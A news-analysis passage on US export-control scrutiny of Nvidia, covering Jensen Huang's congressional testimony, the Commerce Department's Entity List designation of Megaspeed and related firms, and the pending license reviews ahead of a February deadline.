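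Lawmakers questioned Huang on 1 and 3 December. He testified privately to two House committees, CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* reported, and then appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia executives faced about 25 hours of questions that week, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). Nvidia has also received subpoenas as a witness, rather than as the focus, in criminal investigations of chip smuggling, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

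BIS filed the Megaspeed listing hours after Huang's return. The interagency End-User Review Committee made the formal decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The listing doesn't take away the chips Megaspeed and the six related firms already have.

Megaspeed's owners could try to continue under a new company name. BIS's rule on affiliates might cover such a company automatically, but it is suspended until January. A new company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand would still need a license for advanced chips under the November rule. However, BIS would treat its application with the same suspicion only if it recognized the connection to Megaspeed.

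How BIS handles license applications will show Commerce's intentions better than anything the department had done by early December. If reviews still take months, as they did in the spring, some operators will have to cut off their Chinese customers at the 17 February deadline, before Commerce has decided on their applications.
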